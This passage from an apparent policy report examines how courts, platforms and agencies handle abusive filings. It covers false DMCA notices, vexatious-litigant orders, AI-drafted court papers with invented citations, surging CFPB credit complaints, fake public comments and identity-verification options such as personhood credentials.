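According to TorrentFreak (2022), Bungie first tried a DMCA subpoena, which can identify only an alleged infringer, not the sender of a false notice. Google eventually handed over its account records in June, and they showed that both of the main fake accounts had used the same home internet connection. Bungie's own records linked that connection to a customer who had ordered a soundtrack to an address in California. Minor had also put his real name and that address on a counter-notice he sent YouTube against one of his own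 false notices.

Few victims could have done this. A fan whose video was removed would have had no customer database to search and would have needed a court's help to see Google's records.

Bungie could easily prove what Minor knew because he admitted that he had "gravely messed up" and didn't oppose its motion. In other cases, the state-of-mind requirement is "typically insurmountable," law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*. The amount is also unusual. TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* (2024) reports that both sides agreed on $150,000 for each of 54 copyrighted works. The judge didn't calculate Bungie's actual losses, so the amount is a poor guide to what the next victim could recover. The judgment also doesn't show that Minor could pay.

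Of the four cases, Google's comes closest to involving the kind of hidden operator that automated filing might make common. Google alleged that two men in Vietnam had used at least 65 accounts to remove competing T-shirt sellers from its search results. They claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and in one company-name field they typed "this is funny game." Another company they named was listed at an Albuquerque home whose owner had never heard of it. A large retailer lost more than $5 million in sales around the 2022 holidays, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million in advertising revenue from that retailer alone.

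In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment against two men accused of sending false notices. The judgment came ten months after Google sued, and the court had turned down its first request. The men never responded, so the allegations were not tested at trial. Google's complaint had asked for damages, but by the end it was no longer seeking money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The court permanently banned the men from sending false notices and from creating Google accounts. Google can enforce the account ban only if it recognizes the men when they open accounts under other names.

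### Forged orders and complaints to the bar

In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021), the law professor Eugene Volokh documents forged court orders that people sent to Google to get web pages removed, and lawsuits filed for the same purpose against defendants who apparently did not exist. In these lawsuits, the plaintiff claims to have found the author of a critical post, and the supposed author promptly agrees to an order against it, while the real author never hears of the case.

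Forging a federal judge's signature is a crime, and a company can often expose a forgery by looking for the order in the court's records. That check doesn't work when the lawsuit named a fake defendant, because the judge really signed the order. Courts rely on each side to challenge the other's claims, which an invented defendant won't do.

A complaint to the bar, which disciplines lawyers, puts pressure on a target's lawyer as well as on the target. Harrison Dupré's *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts* includes an anonymous lawyer's account of a Florida couple who owed their homeowners' association a few hundred dollars. The couple sued the association without a lawyer, using AI to draft as many as 12 filings a day. They later filed AI-generated bar complaints against individual lawyers in the case and claimed to have reported them to the FBI. The court eventually dismissed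 the couple's claims permanently.

This is one side's account of one case, so it can't show how common the tactic is, but the penalties for it are weak. A state bar is not a federal agency, so § 1001 normally doesn't apply. In Florida, under *Tobkin v. Jarboe* (1998), a lawyer can't sue for defamation over a bar complaint that the complainant kept confidential. This protection has a good reason, since clients whose lawyers have stolen from them need to be able to complain without being sued. Even if a bar makes complainants swear that their facts are true, a couple who sincerely believe a chatbot's theory of a criminal conspiracy haven't committed perjury.

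### Whether a few prosecutions are enough

With so few cases, someone who sends a single false notice under an invented name has little reason to fear a penalty. Because p and q are both tiny in the deterrence model, a five-year maximum sentence adds little to the expected penalty.

But a small number of people may be responsible for much of the harm, and making so many calls makes them easier to catch. If each hoax call carried an independent 1% chance of leading the police to the caller, someone who made 375 calls would have a 98% chance of being caught. Imprisoning that person prevents further calls, whether or not it deters anyone else. The Department of Justice's *Former Atomwaffen Division Leader Sentenced for Swatting Conspiracy* describes another example besides Filion, a neo-Nazi who received 41 months for his part in hoax calls against journalists, a university and a historic African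 American church.

This reply is strongest for swatting, because police departments take every bomb threat seriously and share what they learn. It is weaker for takedown notices. If only one false notice in 100,000 is traced to its sender, a person who sends 375 has a 0.4% chance of being caught. The chances may not be independent either, since someone who hides once may be able to hide the same way every time.

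The known cases also make senders look easier to identify than they are. Filion advertised his services, Minor signed a counter-notice with his own name, and Google linked one of the T-shirt defendants to an account that had posted a video recommending fake notices. Senders who left no such clues may never be caught, so the known cases don't show how many of them there are.

Stopping one prolific sender helps most if few others are ready to replace him. Making hundreds of convincing hoax calls used to take time and some nerve, which probably kept the number of people like Filion low. Software that could make the calls or write the notices would let more people operate on that scale, and prosecutors would have to investigate each of them separately.

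## Orders that bar a named person from filing

A vexatious-litigant order requires a named person to get a judge's permission before filing, so it can block an abusive lawsuit before the target has to respond. It works even against someone too poor to pay a fine. But a court needs a name to put on the order, and usually a record of abusive filings under that name.

### Who counts as vexatious

California's definition, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, covers anyone who has lost at least five lawsuits in the past seven years while representing themselves. Small-claims cases don't count, but a case that the person has left pending for two years without good reason does. A self-represented person can also qualify in other ways:

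- They lose a case and then repeatedly try to relitigate it against the same defendant.
- They repeatedly file meritless papers within a single case, or use other frivolous or delaying tactics.
- A court has already declared them vexatious over much the same facts.
- They are under a domestic violence restraining order and bring a meritless suit that harasses the person it protects.

A man who sues his former wife while such a restraining order is in force can therefore qualify with a single suit.

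The judge can then issue a "prefiling order", as California calls it, at a party's request or on the court's own initiative. Under the rules on these orders, also in FindLaw (2025), the person needs a presiding judge's permission to file new litigation without a lawyer in any California state court. The presiding judge may allow a case only if it appears to have merit and isn't meant to harass or delay, and may require security for the defendant's costs. Anyone who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

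In *Shalant v. Girardi* (2011), the Supreme Court of California held that a prefiling order doesn't cover someone who starts a case with a lawyer, even if the lawyer later leaves the case. This exception makes sense if the risk of losing their licenses leads lawyers to turn away abusive clients.

US federal courts can issue filing injunctions under their general powers, without requiring a fixed number of lost cases. Under *Safir v. U.S. Lines* (1986), federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont consider the person's record of harassing or repetitive suits, their motive, whether they have a lawyer, the expense they have caused, and whether a milder sanction would be enough. Under *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), federal judges in the western states must give the person a chance to object, list the abusive filings, explain what makes them frivolous or harassing, and keep the order narrow.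 These steps protect honest litigants, but a judge must repeat them for each person the court wants to bar.

### What the clerk does with a listed name

A California court that issues a prefiling order sends a copy to the Judicial Council, the state courts' policymaking body. The standard form, the Judicial Council of California's *Prefiling Order* (2018), instructs the clerk to send the copy by fax or mail. The Council keeps a statewide list of people subject to these orders and sends it to clerks every year.

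When a listed person submits a new suit without a lawyer, the clerk cannot file it until a judge gives permission. In the Santa Clara County Superior Court, clerks file the papers if the judge agrees and otherwise return them to the applicant. The named defendant does not have to answer a suit that the judge rejects.

Clerks sometimes mistakenly file a case from a plaintiff on the list. Trellis' *Moris Sakhai v. Tsendeekhuu Ganbaatar* describes one such case, which a Los Angeles clerk filed in October 2017, 11 months after a judge had declared the plaintiff vexatious. Any party can then file a notice that the plaintiff is on the list, which automatically halts the case. The court dismisses it unless the plaintiff gets permission within 10 days. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a defendant who has never heard of the list may hire a lawyer and respond instead.

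The system depends on matching names. The Judicial Council of California's *Vexatious Litigant List* (2024) includes one construction company four times, each under a different version of its name. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *List of Vexatious Litigants Subject to a Prefiling Order* has a column for other names a person has used, and often gives a prisoner's identification number, which is harder to confuse than a name. Florida clerks have no automated check, so each new name on the list adds to their work, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025).

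### England's three orders and Ireland's one

England has a graduated system of civil restraint orders. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 3C* bases all of them on claims or applications that a judge has found "totally without merit."

| Order | What triggers it | What needs permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more meritless applications | Further applications in the same case | Normally until the case ends |
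| Extended | Persistent meritless claims or applications | Anything related to the case, in the courts the order covers | Up to three years, renewable |
| General | Persistence that an extended order would not contain | Any claim or application in the courts the order covers | Up to three years, renewable |

A judge held in *CFC 26 Ltd and another v Brown Shipley & Co Ltd* (New Law Journal, 2017) that "persistent" means at least three meritless claims or applications for the purposes of an extended order. Any judge can make a limited order, but only senior judges can make broader ones.

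England's threshold is lower than California's five lost suits, and its system requires less of the target. Whenever judges dismiss a claim or application as totally without merit, they must record that finding and consider a restraint order, even if nobody asks for one. A self-represented litigant who files ten baseless motions in an afternoon could face a limited order in his first case. If he then applies again without permission, the application fails automatically, with no need for another order from a judge or a response from the other side.

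A person barred from filing can still ask for permission to file, but must give the other side at least seven days' notice of each request. A harasser can therefore keep sending his target paperwork, although she can ignore it. Judges decide the requests in writing, without a hearing. If he keeps making meritless requests, the court can bar him from appealing the next refusal.

The same three orders exist in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack the mental capacity to make their own. Kitzinger (2026) sets out the argument for using one against someone who frequently took a local authority to court. The order would save the court time and money, and leave the authority free to deal with people who had "genuine grievances."

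Irish judges rely on their inherent powers instead of a detailed rule. The Isaac Wunder order is named after a man who repeatedly sued the Irish Hospitals Sweepstake over winnings he claimed it owed him, until the Supreme Court barred him in 1967 from pursuing the matter further. Judges can make such an order against anyone who habitually or persistently brings frivolous or vexatious cases, and it can last indefinitely. They can also widen an existing order, as the Court of Appeal did in *Slattery v. Slattery* (2022). Two brothers had fought for more than ten years over 4.5 acres, at a cost greater than the value of the land, and the court extended the order so that one brother needed permission to bring any case against the other.

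### Longer lists since 2022

Judges in several US states are using these orders more often. Law360 reported in late 2026 that California had already added more than twice as many people to its list that year as in all of 2022. Additions had nearly tripled in Texas and risen tenfold in Florida.

These increases suggest that abusive filing has grown, but they measure judges' responses to it. A judge who has recently handled many chatbot-written motions may issue an order sooner than one who saw a similar litigant in 2022. Honest people who file more because drafting is easier could also be put on a list after losing enough cases.

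Florida's figure is the hardest to interpret because the state changed its law in July 2025. Before then, only lawsuits in Florida state courts counted toward the threshold of five, and family and small-claims cases didn't count. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-128* (2025) added both types, as well as comparable cases in federal courts and other states, and extended the period in which cases count from five years to seven. It also let judges declare someone vexatious for repeatedly filing meritless papers in a single case. Law360 attributes at least part of the tenfold rise to these changes.

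Florida's old law reached few people. In March 2025, nearly 25 years after the state passed it, the state's list had 233 entries for 116 people. A working group appointed by the state's supreme court suspected that many more qualified. In its survey, only 27% of trial judges considered the law effective, and 18.2% of circuit judges estimated that improper litigation took up more than a tenth of their workload.

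One man had 11 separate findings against him. Each order covered only one of the state's judicial circuits, so a person barred in Miami could still file in Tampa, and the 11 findings don't necessarily mean that he ignored ten orders. Judges may have to repeat a lot of work when an order covers only part of a state.

Texas's list is longer but still small. The Texas Lawbook put the number at about 400 in a report on a lawsuit filed by six people on the list, including a judge.

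### Bans on people who file with AI

After Donald Sauve returned to federal court in Minnesota with 50 additional filings prepared using chatbots, the court's chief judge, Patrick Schiltz, wrote in an unusually blunt order that any further filings would be "shredded without any additional notice," according to Thubron. The staff had to process each of those 50 documents, and the order saves them from doing so again. It also removes the safeguard of having a judge consider requests for permission to file, who might notice that this time the person has a real claim.

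Florida's appeals courts have instead tried to make self-represented litigants file through a lawyer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings* reproduces a case in which a woman named Gouldy sued an attorney who represented other people in a probate dispute with her. Her appeal raised 15 issues, cited a case that did not exist, and attributed invented quotations to real ones. The court had already warned her twice about frivolous filings. It rejected the appeal and ordered her to explain why it should not bar her from filing there without a lawyer.

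The judges wrote that checking AI-generated briefs "consumes valuable time that could be better spent on other cases." They also attributed some of the extra work to a recent change in Florida that sent them appeals from county courts, which by itself had brought in many more self-represented litigants.

On May 27, 2026, a Florida appeals court went further with another self-represented man, whose AI-generated filings contained misleading arguments and false citations. Perez (2026) reports that the court will accept future filings from him only if a member of the Florida bar in good standing has signed them. This shifts the checking from the court to a lawyer who could lose a license for doing it badly. But he also can't bring even a good case there unless a lawyer will take it.

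### LiveVideo and the borrowed login

A lawyer's signature is a weaker safeguard when someone else uses the lawyer's name. In *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone* (2025), in the Southern District of New York, a company called LiveVideo demanded billions of dollars from National Amusements (then Paramount's parent company), its president Shari Redstone, and others. Midpage's summary of the case describes LiveVideo as a shell company formed in 2023 and controlled by Brad Greenspan. LiveVideo's whistleblower and computer-misuse claims rested on unanswered messages and a "test email."

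The court had early warning that the company's lawyer, Alfred Constants, was not controlling what went out under his name. Magistrate Judge Moses (2024), in *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone et al*, refused to accept one document until Constants filed it electronically with his own login. In February 2025, Moses (2025), in *Livevideo.AI Corp v. Redstone*, told him to show her order to his client and his paralegal. She warned that she would refer him for discipline if he again let anyone use his name or login for papers he had not written, reviewed or authorized.

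By August 2025, Constants had admitted that he had neither written nor reviewed several filings. According to Midpage, the evidence suggested that Greenspan had prepared many of them himself and used the lawyer's login. One brief still contained a line beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text," the National Law Review reports. Moses treated this as a sign that Constants had abandoned his duties under Rule 11, not as an offense in itself. She found the federal claims frivolous and recommended a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and a filing injunction.

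Judge Dale Ho adopted all of these recommendations on September 30, 2025. LiveVideo then needed permission to file further motions in the case or bring related claims in any federal court, but it filed many more motions anyway. Ho found that nearly all of them had signs of AI fabrication, such as leftover prompts and citations to nonexistent cases. LiveVideo's April 2026 response to the defendants' request for sanctions also contained invented citations.

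On June 9, 2026, Ho awarded the defendants $85,056 in legal fees and costs and referred Constants for discipline a second time. He didn't have to examine each motion's merits at length, because a motion that violated the injunction was meritless for that reason alone.

The injunction therefore made the eventual penalty easier to impose, but it didn't keep the motions out. Lawyers in US federal courts file through an electronic system, and the same login works for authorized and forbidden motions. The defendants and the judge still had to deal with the motions, and the fee award came more than eight months after the injunction. The court could at least punish a lawyer and a company that it had already identified.

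### People with no record and people with many names

A court has no litigation history on which to base an order against someone who has never sued before, and complaints that appear to be AI-written come disproportionately from first-time filers. Abusive first-time filers can do considerable harm before they qualify for a list of vexatious litigants.

Tests that count lost cases are also slow. Suppose a man files 20 suits against 20 neighbors in one week. Under California's five-case test, a suit doesn't count until he has finally lost it or left it idle for two years, and in Florida a loss doesn't count while an appeal is pending. By then, each neighbor may have paid for a defense. Tests based on repeated filings within one case work faster against someone who floods a single court, but they don't easily catch a person who files one competent-looking suit against each target.

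The count starts again with each new name a hidden operator uses. If an operator used 1,000 names and filed four suits under each, courts would receive 4,000 suits without any name reaching California's threshold of five. Lowering the threshold to three would cut the number to 2,000, but it would also catch more honest people who had lost three cases. Adding a name to the list would not stop the operator, who could switch to another. A judge who discovered the common source could write an order covering suits the operator files through others.

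If the names belong to real people, the order could punish them instead of the operator who used their names. A woman whose identity had been stolen might need a judge's permission to sue her landlord. In Texas, the office that keeps the list cannot remove her name. She would have to persuade the court that made the order to cancel it, or win an appeal.

If an autonomous agent files in the name of a person already listed as barred from filing, the clerk can refuse the suit without finding out whether a human decided to file it. Punishing the person for contempt would be harder if they didn't know what the agent had done. If the agent's user has no record of abusive filing, the clerk has no order to enforce.

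### Suspending people who send bad notices

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to impose a similar bar on people who misuse their complaint systems. After a warning, a platform must stop processing notices, for a reasonable period, from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The same rule covers people who abuse the platform's internal appeals against moderation decisions. Small companies are generally exempt.

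Platforms have to consider how many unfounded notices someone has sent, what proportion of that sender's notices they make up, how serious the abuse is and, where possible, what the sender intended. The proportion matters because a film studio that sends a million notices will make some obvious mistakes. A thousand bad notices would be 0.1% of its total, but someone who sends 20 notices, all baseless, is probably misusing the system.

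A suspension is quicker than a court order because no judge has to approve it, and it doesn't require proof that the sender lied. But it covers only one platform and eventually expires. It also does little against people with many accounts, such as the two men Google sued over false notices. Platforms must publish the number of suspensions they impose, but that number can't show how many people were behind the suspended accounts.

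### The cost of keeping someone out

The main advantage of a vexatious-litigant order is that the filer must justify a case before anyone else has to answer it. Suppose a man under such an order proposes 100 baseless suits in a year. If a judge takes 15 minutes to reject each one, the court would spend 25 hours on them. Without the order, if each of the 100 defendants had to spend $5,000 on a motion to dismiss, they would pay $500,000 in total. In the deterrence model, the order reduces B, the benefit of filing, because a suit that never reaches the target does her little harm. It can therefore stop people whom no fine would deter, including those who enjoy going to court.

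These orders still leave the court with work, however. If the man uses a chatbot to write 1,000 proposals, rejecting them would take the court 250 hours. England's power to cut off appeals reduces the work each refusal creates, but someone has to look at every request.

These orders can block valid claims. A woman barred from filing without permission after years of hopeless custody suits may later lose her job because of her race. To get permission to sue, she has to show that her case has merit before she can demand her employer's records, which may contain the best evidence. The judge will also know about her history. An order that requires a lawyer's signature could be even harder to satisfy, since a lawyer may not want a client with that reputation or a claim worth only a few thousand dollars.

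Courts have generally accepted this risk. Daily Journal's *Handling Vexatious Litigants* cites 2007 decisions by California's supreme court and the Ninth Circuit upholding the California statute. Irish judges reason that the order leaves the right to sue intact and only requires the person to satisfy a judge first. Texas requires notice and a hearing before a judge makes an order, and lets the person appeal. In Florida, a lost case doesn't count toward the five if the court finds that the person brought it in good faith.

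These safeguards work best when judges use them carefully and reconsider old orders. California's orders do not expire. A listed person can apply to come off the list but must show that the facts behind the order have materially changed. In the California Court of Appeal case *Chaker v. Superior Court*, a man still subject to orders from 1997 and 2001 had asked in 2018 to be removed. In England, a judge would have had to renew an extended or general order at least every three years to keep it in force that long. Renewal takes court time, but it allows an order to lapse when someone has stopped filing abusive cases, without requiring them to prove that they have changed.

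## Identity checks on people who complain or file

A filing ban stops working when the banned person files under a new name. Institutions can prevent this with identity checks that connect each filing to a real person before anyone has to respond. A regulator might send a code to the filer's phone, while a trademark office might ask for a passport. But a check that blocks invented names may still accept a filing made in a neighbor's name.

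### What a check can prove

A check can establish up to four things about a filer:

- They exist, so the name isn't an invention.
- They are the person they claim to be.
- They haven't already filed, or haven't filed more often than the rules allow.
- They chose to make this particular filing.

A code sent to an email address proves only that someone, or some software, can read that inbox. A code sent to a phone is slightly better evidence, because numbers cost money and phone companies often know who their customers are. But if the filer supplied the number, the code doesn't prove that the number belongs to the person named in the filing. An address match compares a name and address with existing records, so anyone who knows where a person lives can pass it.

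An identity document such as a passport is a much stronger check, especially if the filer must also take a live photo for comparison. A digital wallet, a phone app that holds official documents, can prove the filer's identity without the filer handing over a copy of the passport. A personhood credential, which is still mostly a proposal, would prove that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential, without revealing the holder's name.

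| Check | Exists | Is who they say | Hasn't already filed | Chose this filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email code | No | No | No | No |
| Phone code | Weak evidence | No | Weak evidence | Only if the number is known to be theirs |
| Address match | Usually | No | No | No |
| Identity document and live photo | Yes | Yes | If the institution keeps a record | Only if repeated for each filing |
| Digital wallet | Yes | Yes | If the institution keeps a record | If the holder approves each filing |
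| Personhood credential | Yes | No | Yes | If the holder approves each filing |

People can get past even the strongest identity checks, and most checks don't establish that the person chose to file. In the LiveVideo case, the login belonged to a real lawyer, but he hadn't written or read some of the papers submitted under his name. To find out whether someone chose to file, an institution has to ask that person about each filing, for example by writing to an address it already had for them.

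### Five million complaints about credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, forwards people's complaints to financial companies free of charge and expects an answer, normally within 15 days. Most complaints concern credit reports, the records of debts and payments that lenders consult before approving a loan. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) dominate credit reporting. A mistake in a report can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage. But people also have a reason to dispute accurate entries, because a credit bureau has to remove an entry it can't verify in time.

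Credit-reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). The 2025 total was 88% of all complaints the agency received that year. Fewer people than that complained, because one form can produce complaints against up to four companies. The three major credit bureaus drew 5.1 million complaints in 2025, which would have come from 1.7 million people if each person had named all three bureaus once.

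In June 2026 the CFPB blamed the growth in complaints on several overlapping causes. It said that credit repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative credit report entries, were using the complaint system as a business tool, that social media influencers were telling followers to complain, and that AI tools were acting as people's agents. But AI can't explain how the growth began, because total complaints to the agency nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The annual report links the later growth to language models and AI agents mainly on the basis of timing.

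The agency changed the system in two stages. On February 4, 2026, it added warnings that people must click through before they can complain. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, people must attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the entry with the credit bureau. The CFPB may stop processing a complaint if the dispute is still pending or if the person hasn't given the bureau 45 days to resolve it. The warnings are about credit reports, but the Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) notes that they also appear to people complaining about a mortgage or a debt collector.

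The agency announced the second stage on June 24, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Anyone who creates an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency also plans to validate addresses when people submit complaints. None of these measures involves an identity document.

An attestation doesn't identify anyone, but it can make a later penalty easier to impose, because a person who ticked a box next to a clear warning can less easily claim that a false statement was an honest mistake. The agency would still have to show that the statement was false, which may be difficult. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people complaining about each bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. Equifax confirmed this for about 37%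 of complaints, TransUnion for about 30%, and Experian for about 90%. The people complaining about each bureau probably don't differ that much in honesty, so the gap probably comes from how the bureaus record or match disputes.

### How many of the complaints are abusive

According to ProPublica, Experian has told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate. Lenders make a similar point in the American Financial Services Association's *Comment Letter Consumer Complaint Intake* (2025), which describes complaints from people who weren't customers of the company they complained about.

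Consumer advocates reply that nobody has shown abuse on this scale. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) notes that the CFPB itself reported in 2024 that only about 3% of credit-reporting complaints were flagged as possibly coming from an unauthorized third party. After the June announcement, the center objected in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the agency had neither produced evidence of widespread abuse nor explained how it would tell abusive complaints from legitimate ones.

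According to company-reported figures in the CFPB's annual report, companies sent back about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and 63,200 because of an unauthorized third party. Together these were about 9% of the complaints the agency had forwarded. A single credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, and all the other companies combined made fewer than 47,000, so the total depends heavily on how that bureau classifies fraud.

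The bureaus have an interest in calling complaints fraudulent, because they can then close them without investigating. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee both found the bureaus' methods for detecting third parties so broad that the bureaus dismissed legitimate concerns. But the 3% could also be too low, because a credit repair company that imitates its customers well won't be flagged. The CFPB also screens out some suspected third-party complaints before forwarding the rest.

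The outcomes don't settle the argument either. The bureaus reported correcting or deleting something in response to 2.1 million complaints in 2025, which suggests that many people had a real problem. But a bureau might delete an accurate entry because investigating it would cost more. Outcomes also depend on company policy. Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, and the honesty of the people complaining is unlikely to have changed that quickly.

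Outside researchers could look for copied text in the complaints, but this has become harder. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing what people write in their complaints, according to ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*. The bureau also removed the option to consent to publication, so a later administration couldn't simply release the unpublished text.

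The disagreement is partly about the word "illegitimate," which the industry uses both for complaints sent without the consumer's knowledge and for complaints from real people who copied a template or owe the debt they are disputing. An identity check can stop only the first kind. An influencer's followers have real names and phones, and will pass every check in the table. A credit repair customer can read the verification code to the credit repair company over the phone, and an AI agent may be able to read it directly if its user has given it access to their messages.

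### Complaint volumes since the changes

Complaints to the CFPB kept rising after the February warnings. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, a private website's tally of the CFPB's public database, lists 541,194 complaints for January 2026 and 496,920 for February. February's total was lower because the month is three days shorter, but the daily average rose slightly, from about 17,500 to 17,700. By May it was about 21,400.

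Complaints might have risen even faster without the warnings. The warnings may also have discouraged cautious people with real errors in their credit reports, while credit repair companies clicked past them. Whether either happened can't be determined from the total number of complaints.

American Default's series ends in May, before the June announcement, so it doesn't show whether the phone check works. *Vehicle Loan Complaints to CFPB Drop in Second Quarter* (Clark, 2026) reports that complaints about most kinds of lending fell between April and June. But lending complaints are a small part of the total, and almost all of that quarter came before the announcement.

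A better test would compare complaints made online with those made by mail or phone, which don't require the new login. If the check mainly stopped impostors, online complaints should fall and the bureaus should confirm a larger share of the remaining online complaints. A fall in online complaints with a matching rise in letters would suggest that real people were having trouble with the login.

### Real names on fake comments

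Requiring an address is a weak safeguard when someone already has a list of them, as happened in 2017. The Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

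About 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign that broadband companies funded. Contractors were supposed to recruit supporters, but they submitted comments in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. On the other side of the debate, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments under invented names.

An address match would probably have stopped most of the student's comments, because he had made up the people who supposedly sent them, but it would have accepted many of the contractors' comments, which used real people's names and addresses. The Commission could have exposed fraud on that scale by asking a sample of a few hundred of the named people whether they had commented, though this would not have identified every fake.

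The attorney general found the contractors, and three of them paid more than $4 million in total, or about 50 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments. She found no evidence that the broadband companies, which had paid for the campaign, knew about the fraud, so they paid no penalties.

### Verified accounts at the trademark office

The US Patent and Trademark Office checks identities much more strictly than the CFPB. Since August 2022, people have had to prove who they are before filing trademark documents online, with either a government ID or a notarized paper form. The owner of a false trademark registration can use it to get a competitor's products removed from an online marketplace.

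Stricter checks didn't end bulk abuse. In 2025 the trademark office terminated more than 50,000 applications and registrations in a single sanctions order. The identity check covers the person who logs in, but that person may be filing for thousands of businesses. The office has also warned American lawyers about foreign filing firms that offer to pay them for the use of their names and credentials. A lawyer who accepts has a genuine identity and license, so an identity document won't reveal that someone else is doing the work.

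Still, the order shows how much staff time an institution can save once it knows that filings share a source. Chief Judge Jarbou needed three months to fine one man for false citations, whereas the trademark office ended more than 50,000 filings in one proceeding because it could treat them as a single scheme. The office had to investigate first, but the work didn't grow in proportion to the number of filings.

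### How a check brings penalties back

Fines, costs orders and filing bans all depend on q, the chance that a penalty reaches the person responsible. Suppose a court fines half of all abusive filers $3,000 but can trace only one in ten of them. The expected penalty is $150 per filing. If an identity check lets the court trace nine in ten, the expected penalty rises to $1,350 with the same fine and the same number of hearings.

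This works best against someone who would otherwise have invented a name. If the person uses a stolen identity, the penalty still falls on the victim, and the court may take longer to suspect fraud because the name, birth date and address all match a real person. A message to the real person at a known address would often reveal the theft, but it helps only if it arrives before the court acts.

A court can do more when an identity is rented, because the person who lent their name is real, can be questioned, and may have received a traceable payment. The lender can also be fined, which might discourage others from lending their names. But the hidden operator loses nothing unless investigators trace them through the lender, and a lender who needed the money enough to take the risk may be judgment-proof.

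Identity checks also raise c, the cost of filing, if a hidden operator has to pay for each identity. Suppose a usable identity costs $30. If one identity is enough for 1,000 filings, the check adds 3 cents to each. If the institution accepts only five filings per identity, the check adds $6 to each. An identity check therefore does little against bulk filing unless the institution also counts how often each person has filed.

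### Proving personhood without a name

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), a paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and others, proposes a way to count people without identifying them. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them one credential. Their device would then send websites mathematical proof that they held a valid credential. Each website could link the person's repeat visits without receiving their name, and two websites couldn't combine their records to track the person across both.

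A suspension would be harder to escape on a platform that accepted complaints this way. If the two men whom Google sued over false copyright notices had needed a separate credential for each of their 65 accounts, they would have had to involve dozens of other people. The platform could also have suspended them without finding out who they were, because they couldn't have gotten another credential.

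The credential would be less useful in court, where a defendant is normally entitled to know who is suing and needs a name to collect costs. The issuer could keep the name and reveal it on a judge's order, which would restore q. But a whistleblower would then have to trust both the issuer and the judge. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and one person could get several if a website accepted more than one issuer.

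The European Union is closer to having a working system. Regulation 2024/1183 requires each member state to offer residents at least one free digital wallet by the end of 2026, though people don't have to use it. Holders will be able to share only the facts a service needs, such as their age, and use a pseudonym where the law doesn't require a real name. The deadline is still ahead, so there is little evidence of how the wallets will affect complaints or lawsuits.

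The wallets will also let people sign documents electronically, which could help courts deal with filings by autonomous agents. If a court required the holder to approve each filing in the wallet, an agent couldn't complete one without some human action. The approval would make that person easier to hold responsible, whether or not the agent had an identifier of its own. But people routinely approve things on their phones without reading them, so a signature might not prove that anyone had read the filing.

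### Confidential reports instead of anonymous ones

Many institutions have had good reason to accept anonymous reports. A neighbor who thinks a child is being beaten may be afraid of the parents, and child-welfare agencies would rather get an anonymous report than none. But an angry former partner can use the same hotline to send investigators to an innocent family again and again.

Texas's child-welfare agency stopped accepting anonymous reports in September 2023. It tells callers who refuse to give a name that they can report to the police instead, and that it keeps callers' identities confidential. New York's legislature also voted in 2025 to replace anonymous reports with confidential ones.

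Under a confidential system, the agency knows who called but the family doesn't. This protects an honest caller from retaliation and lets investigators notice when one person makes repeated unfounded reports. It also gives prosecutors somebody to charge if the caller lied. But the protection depends on the agency keeping the caller's name secret, and a frightened caller may not believe that it will.

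Asking for a name is also much weaker than verifying one. A malicious caller can give a false name and a number they control. A rule like Texas's may deter honest but nervous people more than malicious people who hide their identity. Measuring this would require comparing the number of reports and the share that investigators confirmed before and after the change. If reports fell and the confirmed share didn't rise, the rule would be deterring true reports as well as false ones.

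US securities law offers another compromise. A whistleblower can report fraud anonymously to the Securities and Exchange Commission and still qualify for a reward, but they must report through a lawyer and reveal their identity before the Commission pays. The lawyer's involvement discourages invented tips and keeps the whistleblower's name from the agency during the investigation. This works when a large reward might pay for the lawyer, but a complaint about a landlord or a credit report rarely offers one.

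### Honest people who fail the check

The disputed share of CFPB complaints that are abusive matters because every check turns away some honest people. Suppose a check stops 90% of abusive complaints and 5% of honest ones. The table shows the effect on a million complaints if 3% were abusive (the figure advocates cite for suspected third parties) or if 80% were (which would fit Experian's "vast majority").

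| Share that is abusive | Abusive complaints stopped | Honest complaints stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 27,000 | 48,500 |
| 80% | 720,000 | 10,000 |

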